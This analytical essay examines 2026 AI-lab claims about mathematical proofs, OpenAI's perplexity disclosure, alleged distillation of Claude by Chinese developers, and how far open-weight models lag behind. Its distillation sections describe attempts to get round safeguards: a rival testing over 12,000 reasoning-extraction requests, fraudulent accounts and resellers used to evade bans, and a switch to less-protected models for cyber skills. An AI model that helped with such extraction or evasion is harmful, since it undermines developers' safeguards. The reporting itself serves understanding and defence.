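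Hassabis called the episode "embarrassing", and the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. GPT-5 was already on sale and the papers were public, which made the claim easy to check. If the model had been unreleased and the results unpublished, the correction would probably have taken much longer.

Understanding AI reports that on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture. This was the company's first fairly well-known result of the year. That summer it claimed ten more advances by GPT-6 Astra, then an internal model. One improved a limit, unchanged since 1978, on how densely spheres can be packed. OpenAI put the cost of the model's output at $2,000, but Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* points out that this figure excludes the cost of training the model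 and paying the researchers.

Anthropic then announced that an unreleased model had made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis. Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi* reports that the model worked for about a day and a half, split the job among 60 agents and tried 650 ideas. Anthropic's mathematicians checked the result, then confirmed it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

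In September, OpenAI claimed that its internal model had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems" but did not name them or say when it would publish the solutions. Outsiders could not check the claim, and some mathematicians complained.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether smooth three-dimensional motion can ever break down, with a quantity such as speed becoming infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that it can. The company credited an internal model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

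About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. A hundred of them started with the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid, and found a breakdown in them after roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then concentrated on the full problem. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages, and that a customer would have paid $15 million for the same effort. That price is less than 1% of the $2 billion gain in the financing example.

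OpenAI also spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it. It published the code with the written proof, so outsiders can repeat the check without access to the model. By late November, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, was describing the problem as solved.

The dispute was mainly about credit. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a line of work it had learned about from them, and whether their private material had contributed. OpenAI said it had not accessed their data during the work, and Altman said the two approaches appeared different. But the company could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

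Buckmaster also said that OpenAI first told him its model had been given only the problem statement, and that he later learned a team had tried several approaches. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show how much of the proof the model found without help, which is what investors and rivals most want to know.

The contest also encouraged people to publish before they were ready. Buckmaster said outside pressure had led him and Alpöge to release their own results in write-ups he was unhappy with. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a joint statement criticising OpenAI for announcing its proof without taking time to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

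### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts included claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Producing the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

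If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for a little over 9% of the problems. This figure is rough, because OpenAI may have left out correct answers it thought uninteresting. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted the company to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of mathematics the model is bad at.

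OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also corrected proofs, claims and assumptions in 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and saw that only one had a Lean proof.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the remaining proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only errors someone has found.

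OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about how to release the results, but the panel did not endorse the results. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. Some were very hard to read, and one mathematician said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard University, however, thought the release marked the start of a new era. The manuscripts support September's claim about more than 100 problems much better than the original announcement did, but OpenAI still did not name the model or publish its prompts.

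### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, and said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, it limits how far the usual estimate of the number of primes can be from the actual count.

The outside check took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the vetted statement, not a similar but easier one. Volunteers then used an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could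 not affect the result, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it.

The proof has also become much shorter. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shorter one a day later and found no errors, and Sutherland's independent checks also went well. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he was joking when he said the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

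Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof properly. Rubinstein's draft explanation was 265 pages in late November and still had gaps. Before it awards a prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December, the institute had not decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on Claude could qualify, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

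The evidence for the theorem is therefore excellent, but the evidence for Claude's share of the work comes mainly from Alpöge. He wrote that he steered the research towards the right setting, and that Claude then supplied the decisive step and "far outpaced" him near the end. He also said that Claude compiled the timeline in his note. A company with the same model but no first-rate number theorist might not have got the same result.

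### What overclaiming does to the news

Credit is also hard to check in the experimental sciences, which have no equivalent of Lean. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The enzyme system could be real and important even if Claude contributed less than the announcement suggested.

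Exaggeration makes true announcements less informative. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has reached a milestone. Assume that a developer that has reached it always says so, and one that hasn't makes a false claim with probability f. After hearing the claim, the rival should believe it with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f)

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has a certain capability, and the developer then claims to have it. If developers with the capability always claim it and those without it do so 5% of the time, the claim raises the rival's estimate to 69%. If those without it claim it 50% of the time, the estimate rises only to 18%, which is probably too low to justify reorganising a research programme. Even then, a claim is about 96% likely to be true if it passes an independent check that catches 99% of false claims and passes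 all true ones.

A prior of 10% is similar to a forecast made before the Riemann proof, when a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. A claim without proof from a company with a history of exaggeration would have changed their view only slightly. The Lean check made the news far more useful, including to rivals.

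Companies that exaggerate their capabilities may accidentally keep a little secrecy, because rivals don't know which claims to act on. But they lose the cheaper finance that made boasting attractive. Repeated false alarms can also harm honest developers, if investors and officials stop paying attention to any developer's claims.

### OpenAI publishes its pretraining results

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published internal measurements that rivals could use to judge its progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the measurements gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on the same metric, and not cross them until they could monitor AI behaviour better.

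The measure concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. To test it, OpenAI uses material that it kept out of training, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot of company code. For each token, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to p_N, its log-perplexity is

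L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower L is better. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, L is about 0.77. Perplexity is e^L, here about 2.15, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

The post and the summary in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* link these scores to abilities. The perplexities below are converted from OpenAI's figures, assuming natural logarithms.

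| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Upgraded model used on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Range that OpenAI expects models to enter | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Not yet known |

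According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the accompanying graph shows that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between the two therefore came almost entirely from stages of training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 scored much better than GPT-5.2, and another gap separated it from the next model, which was still internal.

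Rivals could learn from this that OpenAI had a stronger base model than its latest numbered one, and that its recent investment in pretraining had paid off. The company attributed the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to automation. That information would help a competitor decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on pretraining, though the competitor still wouldn't know which research ideas had worked.

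Microsoft quickly compared its own model with OpenAI's. It said MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*.

The measure has serious limits, and Mint's *Explained* lists four that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies test on different data. The score does not correspond directly to any useful task, and it misses improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. The score also can't reach zero because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. A small improvement near the lowest possible score could matter more than a larger one far above it.

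Scores per token are also hard to compare across companies, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model averages 0.80 per token on a passage of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 800. Another model that predicts the whole passage equally well but splits it into 900 longer tokens has the same total, but it averages 0.89 per token. That difference is slightly larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even OpenAI's own GPT-4 and GPT-4o split text differently, and Mowshowitz notes that the graph may not correct for this.

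Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspected that the measurements had produced the graph's shape. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admitted to having little held-out data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers warned that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. The measure is probably more useful for following one company's progress than for ranking companies.

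The disclosure is also partly a boast. Its figures make OpenAI's progress look as if it is speeding up, at a time when the company was looking for money, and Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But rivals could learn more about OpenAI's research from the post than from a list of solved problems. The figures are also harder to check than such a list, because OpenAI ran the tests on its own models. Someone who distrusts OpenAI has better reason to believe its competitor's Riemann proof than OpenAI's perplexity scores.

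### Open about results, secretive about methods

The announcements of 2026 give some support to the idea that AI research has a culture of boasting. OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly announced major mathematical results between May and November, despite criticism from thousands of mathematicians. Individuals made claims on social media or their own websites, and a rumour about one company's success prompted another to start an expensive project.

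But this evidence is one-sided, because outsiders see only the results that companies boast about. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The mathematical results showed some of what those models could do. Outsiders don't know how many other milestones the companies have reached without announcing them.

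Developers have also become more secretive about how they build their models. OpenAI published GPT-3's training settings in 2020, but in October 2026 it published hundreds of proofs without naming the model that wrote them. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Hindustan Times notes that developers usually closely guard pretraining measurements like OpenAI's.

These habits are compatible because news of a result can impress investors, recruits and officials without revealing to rivals how to reproduce it. This is particularly easy in mathematics, where a proof is valuable to mathematicians but usually of little direct use in training a model. In AI research, though, the result may itself be a better training method. Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a great many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A developer that made such an advance could still announce that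 its research had sped up, but it would have a strong reason not to explain how.

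## How rivals turn access and news into capability of their own

Anyone who can buy answers from a model can train another model on them, and a rival without access can still act on the news that a capability is possible. Either can help a rival catch up sooner. There is fairly detailed evidence about how many answers rivals have collected, but much less about how much those answers, or the news, helped them.

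### Training on another model's answers

Distillation requires only sending a model questions and saving its replies. Developers routinely use their own large model, the "teacher", to train a smaller and cheaper "student". A rival can do the same with another developer's model, although most leading developers forbid this in their terms of service. The process has roughly five steps.

1. The rival collects questions and tasks in an area it cares about, such as repairing faulty software.
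2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with as much of the reasoning as it can get.
3. It discards bad answers. Automatic tests can check most code, and a model can grade other work.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers, one token at a time.
5. It may then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The teacher can write these tasks or score the attempts.

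The fourth step trains the student to lower its log-perplexity on the saved answers, which is the average negative natural log of the probability it gives each token. A token contributes 1.61 to this average when the student gives it a probability of 0.2, and 0.36 once training has raised the probability to 0.7. The student gradually learns to write what the teacher would have written, without the rival ever needing to see the teacher's weights.

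Distillation saves the most work on problems that the student can rarely solve alone. A student that succeeds once in 200 attempts needs about 200 attempts to produce one correct solution to learn from, while a teacher that succeeds half the time can supply one in about two requests. If the student never succeeds, its own attempts give it no correct solutions, however much compute the rival spends. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that a strong teacher mainly shortens the expensive last stretch between a good model and a nearly leading one.

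Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists reasoning, coding, data analysis and the use of other programs among the skills rivals target. In its own experiments, the company found significant gains in these areas from fewer exchanges (questions and their answers) than rivals had collected. It also found that distillation could help a student model with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gave no figures for the gains and has an interest in tighter controls, so these findings need an independent check.

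Safeguards transfer badly, according to Anthropic, so the rival has to build its own. The student model also misses anything the rival's questions don't cover. The rival learns little about how the developer trained the teacher model, and a student that only imitates its teacher has no obvious way to surpass it.

A distilled copy also goes out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new model during the Chinese developer MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

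### What Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI as saying that Chinese companies had moved beyond collecting a model's reasoning and now combined artificial training data, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning.

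Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. But it said DeepSeek had used some of its requests to make Claude grade answers against set criteria, producing grades that a developer can use to guide reinforcement learning.

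*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a letter to lawmakers in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba and added more companies. The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days, assuming that the two longest campaigns ran for all of May, June and July.

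| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. Better detection could explain some of the increase, and the two totals cover different companies.

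An exchange also isn't necessarily a new training example. Anthropic says that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, used most of its exchanges to tidy up answers it had already collected. It also says that Moonshot answered customers by forwarding almost 300,000 of their requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of those replies for training.

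Rivals also used Claude for ordinary research work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement-learning tasks and study new model designs, and SenseTime used it to write distillation software and monitor training runs. A company can benefit from this kind of help without training on any of Claude's answers, so making the answers less useful for training won't necessarily prevent it.

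Three US agencies supported the accusations in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

None of the three companies accused in Anthropic's February post had responded by the time TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Liu (2026) notes in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims either. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

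Computer Weekly points out that the American developers have themselves been accused of training on other people's data without permission. This makes their complaint less sympathetic, but it doesn't affect whether the copying happened. A better reason for doubt is that outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, payment patterns, request metadata and tips from industry partners, and it published only a small sample of what it found. It also used the accusations to argue for export controls on chips, saying that Chinese progress depends on copying.

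The claim that large-scale copying took place is still quite believable, since two competing developers and three government agencies make it. The claim that copying is the core of these companies' success is much weaker, because Sequoia credits them with world-class researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own. According to an analysis in Just Security, China's gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone, which is compatible with Sequoia's view.

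### Why the defences leak

Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. If a model tries three approaches before finding one that works, the customer may see only a paragraph about the last one, and a student model trained on that paragraph learns less. Some rivals have still managed to extract the reasoning. Anthropic describes one that tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

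Anthropic also uses programs called classifiers to separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones, and it bans accounts it links to a campaign. A single request usually looks harmless, because many honest customers ask for careful data analysis. Thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts reveal the campaign.

Judging accounts one by one would hurt many honest customers. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a classifier catches 95% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, more than 90% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. This may be why Anthropic tries to trace groups of accounts to a particular organisation and can ask suspicious users to prove their identity before it bans them.

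Banning accounts alone doesn't stop a rival for long. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. The American agencies recommend that developers instead subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. The rival would then pay for worse training data and might not notice, but honest customers suspected by mistake would also pay for worse answers, and might not notice either.

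A rival that can't copy skills from one model can also try another. Zhipu tried to copy cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's top model, which they considered less protected. One developer's safeguards are therefore less effective if a competitor sells a similar model without them.

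A large grey market sells access to Claude in China, where Anthropic does not offer it. Uren describes middlemen who open accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and, if necessary, travel to poorer countries to recruit people who will pass identity checks in person. Some customers pay 70% to 90% below the official price. The middlemen can afford these discounts partly because they use free trial credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers.

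A rival that buys these records doesn't need an Anthropic account. Martindale considers direct attacks fairly simple to stop but purchased conversations much harder. To block them, a developer would have to identify every reseller among its customers, including those whose users are not distilling anything.

Restricting access to the model works better. Anthropic said in September that it had not observed any distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But the developer gives up the income it would have earned from selling the model widely.

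### What news of a breakthrough is worth

News can help a rival that has no access. An existence proof, meaning evidence that something can be done, affects which projects a company should pay for. Let p be the company's estimate of the chance that a project works, v the value of success and c the cost. The project is worth funding if

pv > c

A $500 million project that would be worth $2 billion if it succeeded needs a chance of success above 25% to be worth funding. A company that puts the chance at 15% will turn it down. If a competitor then succeeds, the company's estimate might rise to 80%, and the project would be worth funding even if coming second halved its value.

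News also affects how long people persist. A team that has tried four methods without success may conclude that the goal is out of reach. Learning that someone else has reached it gives the team a reason to try a fifth. The team still doesn't know which method will work, and it may lack the staff or chips to find out.

However, serious rivals may already be working on the same capability. A company that already gave the project a 40% chance of success would have funded it without the announcement, so the news can change only how many people and chips it assigns. An announcement should therefore matter most when it surprises companies that could have done the work themselves.

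Cottier estimated that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected. DeepMind had already started to build larger language models, but Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the work at both DeepMind and Google by about six months.

Excitement about GPT-3 took off when people with access to the model began to post examples of what it could do, rather than earlier, when OpenAI published the paper. Outsiders who try a model can produce more convincing news than the developer's own announcement, so news and access are hard to treat as separate causes.

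### Two tests, o1 and the Olympiad

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 passed several of the same test scores, so *How far behind are open models* counts this as a lag of 4.3 months. Open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

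The existence-proof argument fits this history fairly well. OpenAI had shown that a model could improve greatly by reasoning at length before answering, and DeepSeek matched it quickly. Buck's story that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew the training method also suggests that some had not been pursuing it. But four months is a short time to start, finish and release a project like this, so DeepSeek may well have begun before OpenAI's announcement.

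Access to o1-preview, which was on sale during those four months, makes the test even harder to interpret. The American agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The models on the list that clearly came out before R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, neither of which was built to reason at length, and o1 is not on the list. DeepSeek could have used GPT-4o's answers for other parts of R1's training, but the agencies' advisory does little to show that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from OpenAI.

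The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad is a better test of how news helps rivals, because nobody outside OpenAI could send questions to the experimental model that scored 35 out of 42 that July. About four months later, in late November, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported that the model had also solved five of the six problems. DeepSeek said it had trained one model to check proofs and used its assessments to train another to write them.

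DeepSeek graded itself, and it had months to work on problems whose solutions were already public, so the two results are not fully equivalent. But it couldn't have distilled OpenAI's experimental model. At most, it could have learned from weaker models that were commercially available.

The objection that rivals were already trying has some force even here. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same score within days of each other, which suggests that several developers had been working towards it. An annual contest also gives everyone the same target without any boasting. The case shows that a rival can quickly match a result without access to the model that first achieved it, but it doesn't show that the announcement made the rival any faster.

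### How methods spread after GPT-3

GPT-3's capabilities took much longer to reach the public than to reach OpenAI's strongest competitors. DeepMind had a better model after seven months, but the first successful replication of GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came after 23 months. Rethink Priorities identified nine similar models that other developers built in between by making small changes to existing methods. None of these developers made their weights widely available, so a count of downloadable models would have missed almost all of the early spread.

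The main obstacles were compute and then finding people who knew how to train models of this size. The data was cheap by comparison, and most of the necessary ideas were public. Two years later, the job had become much easier.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3, 2020 | OPT-175B, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
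| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta paid about an eighth as much for compute as OpenAI had. Part of the saving came from Meta's chips, which were up to six times as efficient, rather than from copying. Published methods and free software also helped, and they mattered more to companies with less experience. Cottier estimated that a developer with $2 million for compute would need talent found only at the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, it would have room for more mistakes, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would be enough.

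GPT-3 is only a rough guide to later models, because frontier developers now publish less about their methods but sell access far more widely. Rivals therefore have to rely more on the models' answers than before.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Most measurements of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps. If an open model released on date D gets a score of S, and the first closed model to score at least S came out on date T, the lag is

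D − T

Epoch AI applies this idea to an index that combines the results of many tests. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, on 18 November 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index in much the same way.

*How far behind are open models* sets a series of target scores on each of 17 tests, usually five percentage points apart. For each target, it measures the time from when a closed model first passes it to when an open model does. This produced about 110 usable measurements. Many models had no scores on some of the tests, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether a missing model would probably have changed the result. The human researchers overruled it in some cases.

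Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds newer figures for particular skills.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined index, from January 2026 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
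| *How far behind are open models* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The UK AI Security Institute has also put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which agrees with Epoch's figure.

The difference between public and private tests probably matters most. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so its model may look better on them than it really is. The researchers suspect that the gap is even larger in real work. But testers often run open models through outside providers to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores, which could explain some of the gap on private tests.

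The rise from three months to four is not strong evidence that open developers are falling further behind, because the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is wide. It runs from 148.4 to 159.3, or from slightly below GPT-5 to slightly above GPT-5.5.

These figures are also backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that how long ago the leaders were at a rival's present level can differ from how long the rival will need to reach the leaders' present level. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to eight points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover that distance. A rival progressing at the same pace would need just as long, even though it was only four months behind by the usual measure.

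The effect of a few months' lag also depends on how capable the models are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1 in early 2025, however close it came to the frontier on tests. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. A rival can therefore become a commercial threat without getting any closer to the frontier.

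### When the clock starts

Suppose a developer reaches a capability internally in month 0, announces it in month 3 and releases the model in month 8. A rival matches it in month 11. The lag is 11 months from the internal result, 8 from the announcement and 3 from the release.

All of these are correct, but they measure different things. A customer who wants to know how soon a cheaper alternative will appear should count from the release, while someone who wants to know how long the developer had the capability to itself should count from month 0. Nearly all published figures run from release to release, so they leave out any time the leader spent using the model privately.

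OpenAI's o3 shows how much a rival's measured lag can depend on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, which came out on 27 January 2026, scored slightly higher than o3 on Epoch's index. The lag was about nine months from o3's release, or 13 months from its announcement if the announced and released versions were about equally good.

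It is also uncertain when an open-weight model first matched o3. Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen model in July 2025 that scored only 1.5 points below o3, well within the margin of error. If that counts as a match, the lag from o3's release is just over three months instead of nine.

The hidden period was even longer for o1, which OpenAI had in an early form at least ten months before release. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, but more than 14 months after OpenAI had that early form. The longer figure overstates how long OpenAI had a model as good as o1-preview, because the early form was presumably worse, but it better reflects how long OpenAI knew that the approach worked.

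A rival can hide its progress too. DeepMind had Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish the paper until a year later, and Cottier estimated that nine months of that delay were avoidable. To outsiders, DeepMind appeared to be 19 months behind GPT-3's publication, but it was actually seven months behind. Release dates therefore overstate the leader's head start if the rival delays publication, and understate it if the leader delays.

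The leading developers are closer rivals to one another than open-weight models are to any of them. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of each other that scored 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6 on Epoch's index. The best open model's four-month lag is little help in estimating how long any of these three could stay ahead of the other two.

### Copying, news or independent discovery

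A rival that matches the leader after a short lag may have distilled the leader's model, acted on its announcement, hired its staff, stolen its files or found the same method independently. Often it will have done more than one, and a release date can't show how much each contributed.

The evidence for copying is the most concrete, because requests to a model leave records. Anthropic caught MiniMax's February campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing matched MiniMax's published plans. This is good evidence that MiniMax collected answers to train that model. Only MiniMax could measure how much the answers helped, because that would require training the same model again without them and comparing the two.

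The compute gap is weaker evidence of distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If companies with so much less compute stay only a few months behind, they must be saving effort somewhere, and distillation is one way to do that. But Meta's eightfold saving on GPT-3 came largely from waiting for better chips, and followers also avoid many of the leader's failed experiments.

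When news influences a company's work, outsiders see hardly any evidence of it. Cottier interviewed people who had worked on the models but still couldn't tell whether inside knowledge, the GPT-3 paper or the later excitement had sped up DeepMind and Google. Near-simultaneous releases don't prove independent discovery either, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can learn from one another's products and former staff.

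Restricted and unreleased models may eventually provide a better test. If rivals match Mythos-class models about as quickly as they match models on public sale, selling access probably matters less to their progress than the accusations suggest. If they take much longer, the case that they rely on copying becomes stronger. But developers tend to restrict their most advanced models, which are harder to match anyway, so a fair comparison would have to allow for that.

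## What developers did with their strongest models in 2026

A developer that has doubts about selling its best model has several options. It can delay the release while it tests the model, or release it only to a few partners. It can sell the model to everyone but block some of its abilities, usually with a second program that detects forbidden requests and passes them to a weaker model. It can also sell only a weaker model and keep the stronger one, or release nothing.

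A developer that delays a model loses all sales of it, but only for a time. Blocking an ability loses only the customers who need it, though some users will try to get round the block. Selling a weaker model hides the stronger one from rivals, but if the two are close in ability, it may also give away most of the stronger model's advantage. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that Sol, which costs a quarter as much as Astra, nearly matches it on one coding test.

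Developers used all of these options in 2026.

| Date | Model | What the developer did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Partners only | Hacking skills too dangerous for general use |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | General release with some abilities blocked; offline from 12 June to 1 July | Safeguards now strong enough; suspension followed a government order |
| Late June | GPT-5.6 Sol | Approved partners first | Request from the US government |
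| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Staged release with cyber abilities limited | Cyber risk |
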